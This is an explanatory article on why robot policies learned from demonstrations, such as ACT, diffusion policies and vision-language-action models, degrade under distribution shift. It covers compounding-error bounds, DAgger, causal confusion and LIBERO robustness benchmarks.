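# Skill without comprehension in learned robot policies: why behaviour degrades under distribution shift

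## How robots learn from demonstrations, and what understanding would add

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, teaches a robot a task by training a neural network to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations. Each demonstration is one recording of a person or another controller doing the task, with the observations and actions at each moment. Roboticists call the trained network a policy, a function that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into its next movements.

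Learning from demonstrations spares engineers from writing down the physics of the task. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, trained a two-armed robot to open the lid of a small condiment cup. They argue that accurately modelling how the cup slides and bends would have taken a great deal of engineering for that one task, and that a policy that nudges the cup and reacts to camera images is much simpler. The tasks have since grown harder. In April 2026, Ai, Amin and colleagues reported in *π0.7* that a single model from the company Physical Intelligence could fold laundry and operate an espresso machine. Yet policies of this kind can fail after changes that would hardly trouble a person, such as a moved cup, a tilted camera or a request for a different object. These failures are partly due to the training objective.

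### From fifty recordings to a policy

Suppose a robot arm faces a table with a red cup, a bowl, a milk carton and a basket, and is told to "pick up the red cup and place it in the basket". This task is close to one of the field's standard tests. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 simulated manipulation tasks, including LIBERO-Object, a suite of ten that require the same pick-and-place movement with different objects. The cup stands in for groceries such as ketchup, butter and milk, which are named in the instructions that *TGRPO* (2025), a paper on training robot policies, lists for this suite.

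Learning from demonstrations starts with a person controlling the robot as it performs the task. For each LIBERO task, human experts recorded 50 demonstrations by steering a simulated arm by remote control. On the physical robot that Zhao and colleagues built, the operator moves a small pair of arms by hand and a larger pair copies them, while the system records the joint positions and the images from four cameras 50 times a second. Each demonstration lasts 8 to 14 seconds, or 400 to 700 time steps, so 50 demonstrations provide roughly ten minutes of data.

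In symbols, a demonstration is a sequence $(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots)$, where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ (the images and joint positions) and $a_t$ is the movement command that the person gave at that moment. Behaviour cloning trains the policy by supervised learning to output the demonstrator's action for each recorded observation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,a_t,\,\ell)\sim D}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(o_t,\ell),\,a_t\big)\Big]$$

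Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $\ell$ the instruction, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with its adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a number that grows as the policy's output departs from what the person did. Training adjusts the weights so that, on average over all the recorded moments, the policy's output is as close as possible to the demonstrator's action. If the policy outputs probabilities over actions, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded action. Minimising this loss means maximising $\sum \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$, and lecture slides from the University of Washington present behaviour cloning in essentially this form.

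The formula contains no term for whether the cup ends up in the basket. LIBERO defines success as a logical condition, such as In(cup, basket), which the simulator checks, but behaviour cloning does not use it. The average also covers only moments that the demonstrator reached, and a policy controlling the arm will reach others. The loss also does not depend on why an observation predicts an action. If the cup were just to the left of a blue plate in every recording, a policy that located the plate and reached to the left of it would score as well as one that located the cup. The plate would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but is not what makes the action right.

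After training, engineers let the policy control the robot. Each attempt, which ends in success, failure or a timeout, is called a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task. Zhao and colleagues ran 25 rollouts per real-world task, placing the objects at random along a 15-centimetre line. Their robot slotted a battery into a remote control in 96% of rollouts and opened a condiment cup in 84%. It threaded a velcro cable tie through its own loop in only 20%, although that task had twice as many demonstrations. The tie was black against a dark background and filled few pixels, so its exact position was hard to determine from the images.

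### Three families of policy

Those figures come from a method called ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which uses a transformer, a type of network suited to sequences. ACT uses the camera images and joint positions to predict target positions for both arms over the next $k$ time steps. The policy outputs these targets all at once, as an action sequence, also called an action chunk. Across four simulated settings, Zhao and colleagues found an average success rate of 1% when the policy predicted one step at a time and 44% when it predicted 100. The rate fell slightly for even longer sequences, where the robot acts for a long time without new camera images. They attribute the gain largely to there being fewer points at which errors can accumulate.

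A diffusion policy produces a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, train the network by adding noise to a demonstrated sequence and having it predict that noise, given the camera images. In use, the policy repeatedly subtracts the predicted noise to produce a movement. The robot carries out part of the sequence and then plans again. This design suits tasks with several good solutions. If a bottle stands in front of the cup, some demonstrators will reach round it to the left and others to the right, and a network that averages the two will steer into the bottle. A diffusion policy can represent both routes and commit to one in a given rollout.

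Developers make a vision-language-action model, or VLA, by pretraining a model to link images and text, using large amounts of both, and then training it further to output robot actions. They hope it will already connect the word "cup" with the look of cups when it starts learning actions. The model of Ai and colleagues combines a vision-language model of about four billion parameters (the adjustable weights) with an "action expert" of 860 million, a smaller network that turns the larger one's internal activity into an action sequence. Ai and colleagues concede that earlier VLAs often struggled even with instructions from their own training data unless someone fine-tuned them, meaning trained them further on a smaller dataset for a particular robot or task. Fine-tuning remains a normal way to use these models. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers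 upload data and fine-tune its models for their own robots.

The families overlap. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) compares a diffusion policy with a VLA whose action-producing part is itself a diffusion model, and both output sequences of 30 steps. They also share an objective. Ai and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\big],$$

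which is behaviour cloning with a sequence of actions $a_{t:t+H}$ in place of a single one, a short history of observations, and a context $C_t$ in place of the bare instruction. What they put into $D$ and $C_t$ is less conventional. The data include failed attempts and the robots' own earlier rollouts, and the context carries labels for speed, quality and mistakes, so that the policy can learn from a clumsy episode without reproducing it when the user asks for a good one.

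### The van that had never been off-centre

The best-known difficulty with behaviour cloning came up in work on driving. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) described a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. This first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the correct steering, rather than from a driver. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on real images while a person drove, but he foresaw two problems. The drive might cover too few of the conditions that the network would meet on its own, and a network trained only on accurate driving would have no example of how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

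Two years later, Pomerleau had a version that learned from a human driver in under five minutes, described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990). His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives the details. The network took in a picture of 30 by 32 pixels and chose a steering direction using only five intermediate units. Because the human driver kept to the centre of the road, no picture showed the road from anywhere else. When the van drove itself it sometimes strayed from the centre, and the recordings contained no example for it to imitate there. Long straight stretches caused a separate problem, because a run of near-identical pictures would push the network towards always steering straight ahead, at the expense of what it had learned on bends.

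Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. The software shifted each picture seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, to produce 14 views from a van out of position. It also corrected the driver's steering direction for each view. The van then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed.

The trick works because road geometry determines both what an off-centre camera would see and which way to steer. Recovering after the gripper knocks over a cup is harder, because shifting an image sideways can't produce the new view or the movement needed to recover. Zhao and colleagues note that methods for generating artificial corrections had worked only when a few numbers could describe the scene, or for particular types of task such as grasping. Deliberately disturbing the operator's movements to record some recoveries can ruin a delicate demonstration.

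### Drift from within and changes from outside

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the policy is used. A situation within the range the data covers is in-distribution, and one outside it is out-of-distribution. The boundary is rarely sharp, because a scene can have familiar objects but unfamiliar lighting. However, if the cup always stood somewhere along a 15-centimetre line during recording, a cup half a metre from that line is clearly out-of-distribution.

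Pomerleau's straying van shows self-induced drift, in which the policy's own small errors carry it into situations that no demonstration contains. The same thing can happen in the cup task even if the table, lighting and instruction stay the same. If the gripper comes down a centimetre too far left, the wrist camera shows a view of the rim that appears in no recording, and the policy's next movement is worse than the last.

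External shift comes from a change in the world, and ALVINN was also vulnerable to it. Pomerleau observed that changing the camera's orientation would require an entirely new set of real road images, and a network trained on gently curving artificial roads handled a sharp real bend badly. In the cup task, at least seven things can change, and they do not all require the same response.

| What changes | Example | What the arm should do |
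|---|---|---|
| Object position | The cup stands beyond the area used in the recordings | Reach to the new place |
| Object identity | A tall mug replaces the cup | Adjust the grip to fit |
| Camera | Someone knocks the camera and tilts it slightly | Move exactly as before |
| Lighting | A desk lamp replaces daylight | Move exactly as before |
| Robot starting pose | The arm begins far to the right | Take another path to the same grasp |
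| Instruction | The user asks for the milk carton | Take the carton and leave the cup |
| Room | The same objects stand in another kitchen | Ignore the new background |

A policy that is merely insensitive to its surroundings will cope with the lamp but fail on the milk carton. One that responds to everything in the image may do the reverse. An average success rate "under shift" can therefore obscure which of these defects a policy has. External shift can also cause drift. If a tilted camera puts the first grasp slightly off, the robot ends up in a position from which no demonstrator ever continued.

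### Skill, and four tests of understanding

Skill here means reliable success in-distribution. By that standard, ACT is skilled at slotting batteries but not at threading cable ties. This definition leaves open how the policy succeeds, and that is what understanding would have to add. A usable definition of understanding needs consequences that an experimenter can observe. Four tests provide them, and each has a passing and a failing result in the cup task.

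1. Does the policy follow the object's actual position? Someone slides the cup 20 centimetres to the right. Pass: the gripper goes to the cup. Fail: it closes on the empty spot where the cup stood in the recordings.
2. Does it obey a changed instruction? The scene stays the same and the user asks for the milk carton. Pass: the arm takes the carton. Fail: it takes the cup.
3. Does it recombine known parts? The recordings show the cup going into the basket and the bowl going into a drawer. Pass: told to put the cup in the drawer, the arm does so. Fail: it puts the cup in the basket.
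4. Does it register that the task is impossible or going wrong? Someone has removed the cup. Pass: the arm stops or signals a problem. Fail: it carries nothing to the basket and opens its gripper.

The instruction test checks grounding, the linking of words to the correct object or place in the scene, and policies with excellent success rates can fail it badly. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent policies in LIBERO-Object scenes, two VLAs and two that also learn from predicting future video. It changed the instruction to request a different object that was visible and within reach. Depending on the policy, the arm headed for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%.

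A shortcut would explain this, because each scene in that suite comes with one task, so the image alone is enough to identify it. In another comparison from the same paper, Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence. The VLA π0.5 still completed the original task in 64.9% of LIBERO-Object rollouts, down from 98.2%. In LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them, its success fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. The policy seems to use the instruction mostly where it was needed during training to identify the task.

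The recombination test measures compositional generalisation, which is success at a new combination of parts that each appeared in training. Success can be partial. Physical Intelligence's own announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, the robot completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step verbal instructions. The staff then searched the training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related recordings from a public dataset. It is hard to establish that a combination is new when the training data is that large.

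Whether these tests capture understanding is disputed. They may be too strict. Fifty successful demonstrations contain no instance of a person stopping because the cup is missing, so a policy that fails the last test may lack only an example of stopping. Jiang and colleagues also found that a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a policy's internal activity, could identify the newly requested object with high accuracy even though the arm usually went for the old one. This could be read as a failure to act on a request the policy had registered, or as a lack of understanding, because the information did not govern behaviour. The tests may also be too lenient, since a policy trained on varied enough recordings might pass all four by staying close to its training examples, and philosophers disagree about whether any pattern of behaviour is enough for comprehension.

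## What theory proves about accumulating errors and misleading cues

Theorists have calculated that self-induced drift can cause anything from almost no damage to damage that grows exponentially, depending on what they assume about the task, the policy and the demonstrations. Separately, research on misleading cues shows that a policy can match the demonstrations almost perfectly while responding to the wrong cues.

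### From one error in a thousand to ten lost steps

The standard result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Theorists call the demonstrator the expert. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, and that in the situations the expert meets, the learned policy picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of $\epsilon$ per step. Each step carries a cost between 0 and 1. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a rollout under the policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert, then

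$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Along the expert's path, the policy disagrees with the expert $T\epsilon$ times on average. Each disagreement can spoil every remaining step, and at most $T$ steps remain, so the expected loss is at most $T \cdot T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, a set of Harvard lecture slides (Janson, 2024), makes this argument exact. The slides compare two continuations from each point on the expert's path. In one, the policy acts until the end, and in the other, the expert chooses a single action before the policy takes over. The losses of the two continuations differ only where the policy and the expert disagree, and then by at most $T$. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, shows that these differences add up to the whole gap between policy and expert.

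With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If each wrong action affected only the step on which it occurred, the extra cost would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the task would raise the bound to 40, but would raise the extra cost from isolated errors only to 0.2.

Here, 10 means the equivalent of ten fully bad steps out of 100, averaged over many rollouts, not that 10% of rollouts fail. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal version of the argument that shows how the lost steps are distributed across rollouts. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and a robot that never recovers loses $T-t+1$ steps. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over all $t$, with the numbers above, gives an average loss of about 4.9 steps. Roughly 90% of rollouts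 contain no error, and the others lose about half their steps on average.

In some tasks, the loss comes close to the full 10. Janson's example has three situations: a start, a good one and a bad one. The expert moves from the start to the good situation and stays there, earning a reward of 1 per step. The learned policy takes the wrong action at the start with probability $T\epsilon$, or 10%, and lands in the bad situation. It acts perfectly in the good situation and wrongly in the bad one, which no demonstration contains. Its error rate averaged along the expert's path is only 0.001, but it loses 9.9 units of reward on average. In the cup task from the previous section, the bad situation might be a cup lying on its side, if every recording shows it upright.

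Rajaraman and colleagues found that behaviour cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's example perfectly from a single demonstration. The example therefore shows how badly a policy with a given error rate can perform, but not that cloning would produce such a policy. They then proved that for any learning method there is some task on which the expected loss is at least of order $|S|T^2/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of distinct situations and $N$ the number of demonstrations. In a situation the demonstrations never covered, the learner has to guess, because it does not know what the expert would do or where each action would lead. For a learner that knows exactly how actions change the situation, and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they found a method whose loss grows with $T^{3/2}$ instead of $T^2$.

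### Collecting corrections where the policy goes wrong

If the problem is that no demonstration covers the policy's own mistakes, an obvious remedy is to collect data that does. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010).

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
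2. The policy controls the robot while the system records the situations it reaches, including those off the expert's path.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. Engineers add the labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that performs best on a validation set.

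In the early rounds, the expert can take control part of the time, because a poor first policy would otherwise spend many steps in situations a better one would never reach. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as judging whether the learner's action was right and, if not, what the learner should have done. Pomerleau's shifted road pictures gave ALVINN similar corrections without a person labelling them.

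The guarantee changes because $\epsilon$ now measures disagreement in the policy's own situations. Imagine that the policy controls the robot for a while and then hands over to the expert for the rest of the task. Handing over one step later changes a single action. If the policy and the expert agree on that action, the delay costs nothing. If they disagree, it costs at most some amount $u$, because the expert is there to clean up afterwards. Moving the handover from the first step to the last takes $T$ such changes, so

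$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

The number $u$ measures recoverability. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss when an expert controls everything after it. If the gripper nudges the cup and an expert would need three extra steps to grasp it, then $u = 3$ and the bound for the earlier numbers is 0.3. If the gripper knocks the cup off the table, no expert can complete the task, so $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound returns to about 10. The result of Rajaraman and colleagues puts no limit on $u$, which is why their worst case holds even when the learner may query the expert.

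The comparison between 10 and 0.3 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because $\epsilon$ may differ between the two formulas. A network trained on both smooth demonstrations and awkward recoveries may fit the combined data less well than it would fit the demonstrations alone. The number of rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a 3D racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier approaches. On a physical robot, each round takes more of a person's time and lets an unreliable policy control the robot.

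### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was a common argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the bound suggests. Under their assumptions, if $R$ is the largest total reward available in a rollout, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the policy falls short of the expert by no more than

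$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The penalty does not depend directly on the number of steps, $T$. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, $R = 1$ and the penalty does not grow with $T$. If every step earns a reward of up to 1, $R = T$ and the penalty grows linearly with $T$.

The earlier argument started from an average error rate per step, which doesn't show how the errors are distributed across rollouts. Over 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 could mean that one rollout in ten contains a single disagreement with the expert, or that one in a thousand is wrong throughout. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that a rollout contains any disagreement. That chance is 10% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, which limits the average loss per rollout to 10 steps and 0.1 steps respectively. The policy and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree,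 so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control, and no correction for drift is needed.

The result assumes that training uses the logarithmic loss from the previous section, that the set of candidate policies includes one that acts exactly as the expert does, and that the expert is deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same situation. It also assumes that the policy uses the same weights at every step, as nearly all practical policies do. A separate network for each step would make $\log|\Pi|$ grow with $T$, which would bring back the length penalty.

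Foster and colleagues also proved that when a policy uses the same weights at every step, no method that queries the expert can beat cloning across all tasks, even when every mistake is easy to recover from. They warn that this result may not hold in practice, where the network may be unable to represent the expert exactly.

Human demonstrators may not meet these conditions. People reach for a cup differently from one attempt to the next, and Foster and colleagues found that when an expert's actions vary and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$. Demonstrators may also act on something the cameras did not record, and then no policy that uses only the images can match them.

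The bound is loose, too. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within ten percentage points of the expert's. With 50 demonstrations the formula gives a bound of 2.8, which guarantees nothing because a success rate cannot fall by more than 1. The experimental results were more encouraging. Foster and colleagues trained policies to imitate automated experts on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, and varied the length of the task. As the tasks grew longer, the gap between the policies and the experts stayed level for the walker and shrank slightly in the game.

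### When small errors grow exponentially

A robot arm's commands are continuous quantities, so a policy that outputs a movement of 3.01 centimetres when the expert chose 3.00 has not matched the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes this problem precise by considering a learner that must infer a simple continuous function from $n$ exact examples. The learner can get within about $1/n$ of the true value, but the probability of an exact match is zero. In the formula of Ross and Bagnell, that means $\epsilon = 1$, which makes the bound useless. The analysis by Foster and colleagues also requires a form of exact matching. Rounding every command to a list of allowed values would permit exact matches, but the rounding introduces small errors that can accumulate.

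Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measure error as the distance between the policy's command and the expert's. They choose conditions that look favourable. The system is exponentially stable, which means that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step, like the wobble of a marble settling in a bowl. It is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so similar situations call for similar actions. Even so, there are tasks of this kind on which every smooth, simple policy suffers an expected cost of at least a constant times

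$$\min\big\{1.05^{T}\,\epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\big\}.$$

Here $\epsilon_n$ is the error a learner can achieve on the expert's own situations after $n$ demonstrations, while $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the policy's output may change. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200, so the bound soon reaches its second term, a fixed ceiling. The 5% rate per step comes from systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed for the proof, not from measurements of a robot.

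The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, because a correction that damps an error in one amplifies it in the other. The demonstrations are too few to show which system the learner is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the demonstrated path will therefore amplify errors in at least one of the systems. This holds for any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations. An algorithm that also had a model of how the system responds to commands could be restricted to policies that keep the system stable.

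The result covers policies that are smooth, that respond only to the current situation, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. Simchowitz and colleagues show that their construction fails if any one of these restrictions is dropped. Two popular designs do not meet all of them. A diffusion policy's randomness varies with the situation, and a policy that outputs a sequence of actions does not respond to the current situation at every step.

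In a simulation of one of the difficult systems, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy that output one action at a time did better. It improved further when it output four actions at a time, and did best with eight. But all these learned policies eventually drifted further than random commands or no commands, which shows that much of the error came from the policies' own corrections.

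Action sequences help here because the policy cannot react to its own deviation, and so cannot amplify it, while a sequence is running. Meanwhile, a stable system damps the deviation. This fits the large gain that Zhao and colleagues saw when ACT predicted 100 steps at a time, although they did not design their tasks to test the theory. It also suggests a second reason for the success of diffusion policies. Roboticists usually attribute that success to the policies' ability to represent several ways of doing a task, but Simchowitz and colleagues found the benefit with an expert who has only one way.

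The benefit depends on the system settling down by itself. If the system is unstable, meaning disturbances can grow unless they are constantly corrected, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids this growth when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's corrections keep the system stable.

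The four main results are compatible because they hold different things fixed.

| Result | Main assumptions | Extra cost as the task lengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | A fixed error rate $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations | Up to $T^2\epsilon$ |
| Ross and colleagues | $\epsilon$ measured in the policy's own situations; one mistake costs at most $u$ | Up to $uT\epsilon$ |
| Foster and colleagues | Exact matching is possible; deterministic expert; same weights at every step; capped total reward | No growth |
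| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; stable but unknown dynamics; smooth, simple policy; narrow demonstrations | Exponential in the worst case, up to a ceiling |

The last set of assumptions fits robot arms better than the third, since motor commands are continuous and engineers rarely have an exact model of how a cup will slip. However, the simulated walker also has continuous commands, and longer tasks did not visibly hurt its performance. Errors can grow exponentially in such systems, but they may not in a given task.

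### The brake light

The errors considered so far have been small inaccuracies with no particular cause, but a policy's errors can also be systematic. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network that receives the full images learns to brake when the light is on. Treating an effect of the expert's action as its cause in this way is called causal confusion.

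Suppose a recording has 3,000 frames and ten stops, and the driver brakes for 30 frames at each stop. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong twice per stop, once when braking begins and once just after it ends. That makes only 20 errors in 3,000 frames, or 0.7%, but they fall on the frames that matter most. When the network drives by this rule, the light is off at the start and stays off until the car brakes, so the car never brakes.

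A larger test set would not expose the problem if it came from the same kind of recording. In these frames, the driver brakes 97% of the time when the light is on. De Haan and colleagues distinguish this conditional probability, $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$, from the probability of braking if someone switched on the light regardless of what the driver was doing, $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$. Switching on the light would not affect the driver, who would still brake in about 10% of frames. The recordings contain no such intervention, so ten times as many would only make the 97% estimate more precise.

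*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes how the correlation arises. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the light. If the hazard is hard to see in the images, the light is the best available predictor of braking.

The ten frames in which the driver begins to brake with the light off are evidence against the rule, and a network that fitted them exactly would have to find another cue. When a cue and a cause coincide in every recorded frame, as with the blue plate in the previous section, there is no such evidence, and every loss function gives the same score to a policy that uses the cue and one that uses the cause.

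De Haan and colleagues found both degrees of difficulty in simulated control tasks and Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the observation, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. Every policy had near-zero error on demonstrations held out from training, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others in play, or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in play.

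A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues shows the same pattern. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions on held-out data better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269 in the experiment's units) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although both collision counts varied widely between runs. De Haan and colleagues later reanalysed the experiment and attributed the result to causal confusion, which Wang and colleagues had not done. This interpretation is plausible because past positions reveal past actions. The risk is relevant to robot arms whose policies receive a history of observations.

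The recorded actions do not contain the information needed to resolve the ambiguity, but DAgger can provide it. When the confused policy rolls towards a pedestrian with the brake light off, the expert labels the frame "brake", which breaks the correlation between the light and braking. De Haan and colleagues proposed a more targeted method. An observation with $n$ separate factors has $2^n$ possible sets of causes, so they train a single network that can act with any subset of the factors hidden. They then find the right subset by querying the expert where the resulting policies disagree most, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. In their tests, this took orders of magnitude fewer queries than DAgger. *GABRIL* (2025) records where the demonstrator looks and uses the gaze data in training, which encourages the policy to rely on a traffic light rather than a dashboard indicator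 if the driver was watching the traffic light.

### What the bounds leave open

Most of these theorems describe worst cases. When an upper bound is 10, the true value may be 0.1, and a lower bound shows that some difficult task exists, but not that folding a shirt is one. Engineers could narrow the gap between the bounds and actual performance by measuring the quantities in the formulas, but $u$ is hard to estimate for a physical task, and $\epsilon$ isn't meaningful when a policy can't match the expert's actions exactly.

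The bounds on accumulating error also assume that the expert and the policy face the same dynamics and the same range of starting positions, so that only the policy's own behaviour causes distribution shift. If someone tilts the camera, the error rate in the new images could be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever it was in the old ones. DAgger does not remove this limitation, because the expert's corrections cover only the situations that arose while engineers were collecting data.

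In their work on causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues argue that a policy must rely only on the true causes of the expert's actions to be as robust as possible to distribution shift. Their analysis assumes that observations are already divided into factors, such as a pedestrian and a light, but a camera supplies pixels. Identifying the right cause may also not be enough, because a policy that correctly attends to a cup can still move poorly when the cup is much further away than any in the recordings.

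A low training error also doesn't show which external shift will degrade a policy's behaviour. On the table with the blue plate, a policy that locates the plate can drift as little in rollouts as one that locates the cup. Every bound on accumulating error gives both policies the same guarantee, and they behave differently only when someone moves the cup without moving the plate.

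## Tests that change the scene and keep the policy fixed

To test whether a policy locates the cup or the blue plate beside it, an experimenter can move the cup, leave the plate where it is, and run the policy again. Because the network hasn't changed, a large fall in the success rate must come from the move. Simulators make such tests easy, because a program can shift an object or tilt a camera thousands of times. Many recent tests build on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark the cup task comes from.

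### A test that repeats the training

LIBERO was designed for research on lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another. Developers of VLAs instead fine-tune a model on the demonstrations for 40 of the tasks and report its success rate on the same 40. These tasks form four suites of ten. Besides LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal, there is LIBERO-Spatial, where the instruction identifies a bowl by its surroundings (for example, the bowl next to the cookie box), and LIBERO-Long, where each task has two steps.

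Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, set out how little changes between training and test. They write a task as

$$\mathcal{T} = (\ell, e, G), \qquad e = (\mathcal{W}, \mathcal{O}, R_0).$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $G$ the condition for success, and $e$ the environment, which consists of the visual setting $\mathcal{W}$, the objects $\mathcal{O}$ and their starting arrangement $R_0$. In the usual LIBERO test, only $R_0$ differs from training, by shifts too small for a viewer to notice. A policy that had memorised one movement per scene could therefore score nearly as well as one that located the object every time. Most VLAs now score above 95%, but this does not establish whether they locate the object or repeat memorised movements.

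### One change at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten publicly released policies on 14,000 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, each with one of seven kinds of change. The table gives the percentage success rates of five policies. OpenVLA is an open-source VLA built on a language model with seven billion parameters, and OpenVLA-OFT is a later version that outputs a whole action sequence at once. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5, and π0-FAST is a variant that outputs movements in a compressed code.

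| Policy | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Rewording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
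| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

Averaged over all ten policies, a new camera view lowered performance by 62 percentage points and a new starting pose by 60. A new background lowered it by only 23 and a reworded instruction by 25.

Some of the changes are small, such as turning the camera by two degrees. Others are large, such as placing the camera up to twice as far from the scene or as much as 75 degrees around from its usual position, though Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest. They graded the difficulty of each altered task by how many of four policies solved it, rather than by the size of the change, so the difficulty levels don't show how far someone could move the camera before a given policy failed.

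The wrist camera explains part of the difference between policies. Only the outside camera moved in these tests, so the wrist camera still gave a familiar close-up of the object. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of rollouts with its wrist camera and 16.8% without it. But a wrist camera doesn't guarantee a high success rate, because π0 also receives more than one camera view and fell to 15.8%.

When the arm starts from a different pose, it has to take a different path, even though the cup, the table and the instruction are unchanged. π0 succeeded in 6.6% of these rollouts. If nearly every training recording starts from the same pose, a policy can fit the recordings without learning to find the path from the hand to the object.

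Fei and colleagues also blacked out the cameras. When they replaced every image with a black frame, success fell to almost zero, so the policies need images and were not replaying a movement regardless of what the cameras showed. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. But a black frame is far out-of-distribution, so the drop to almost zero does not show what information the policies take from images.

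The object-layout column mixes two changes, which Fei and colleagues later separated. Adding unrelated objects to the scene barely lowered the success rates of π0 and four other policies, but moving or turning the target object lowered them sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the object usually is rather than what the task requires. That is plausible, but success rates alone can't establish it, because a moved object also requires a new movement. A policy might locate the object correctly and then reach for it clumsily.

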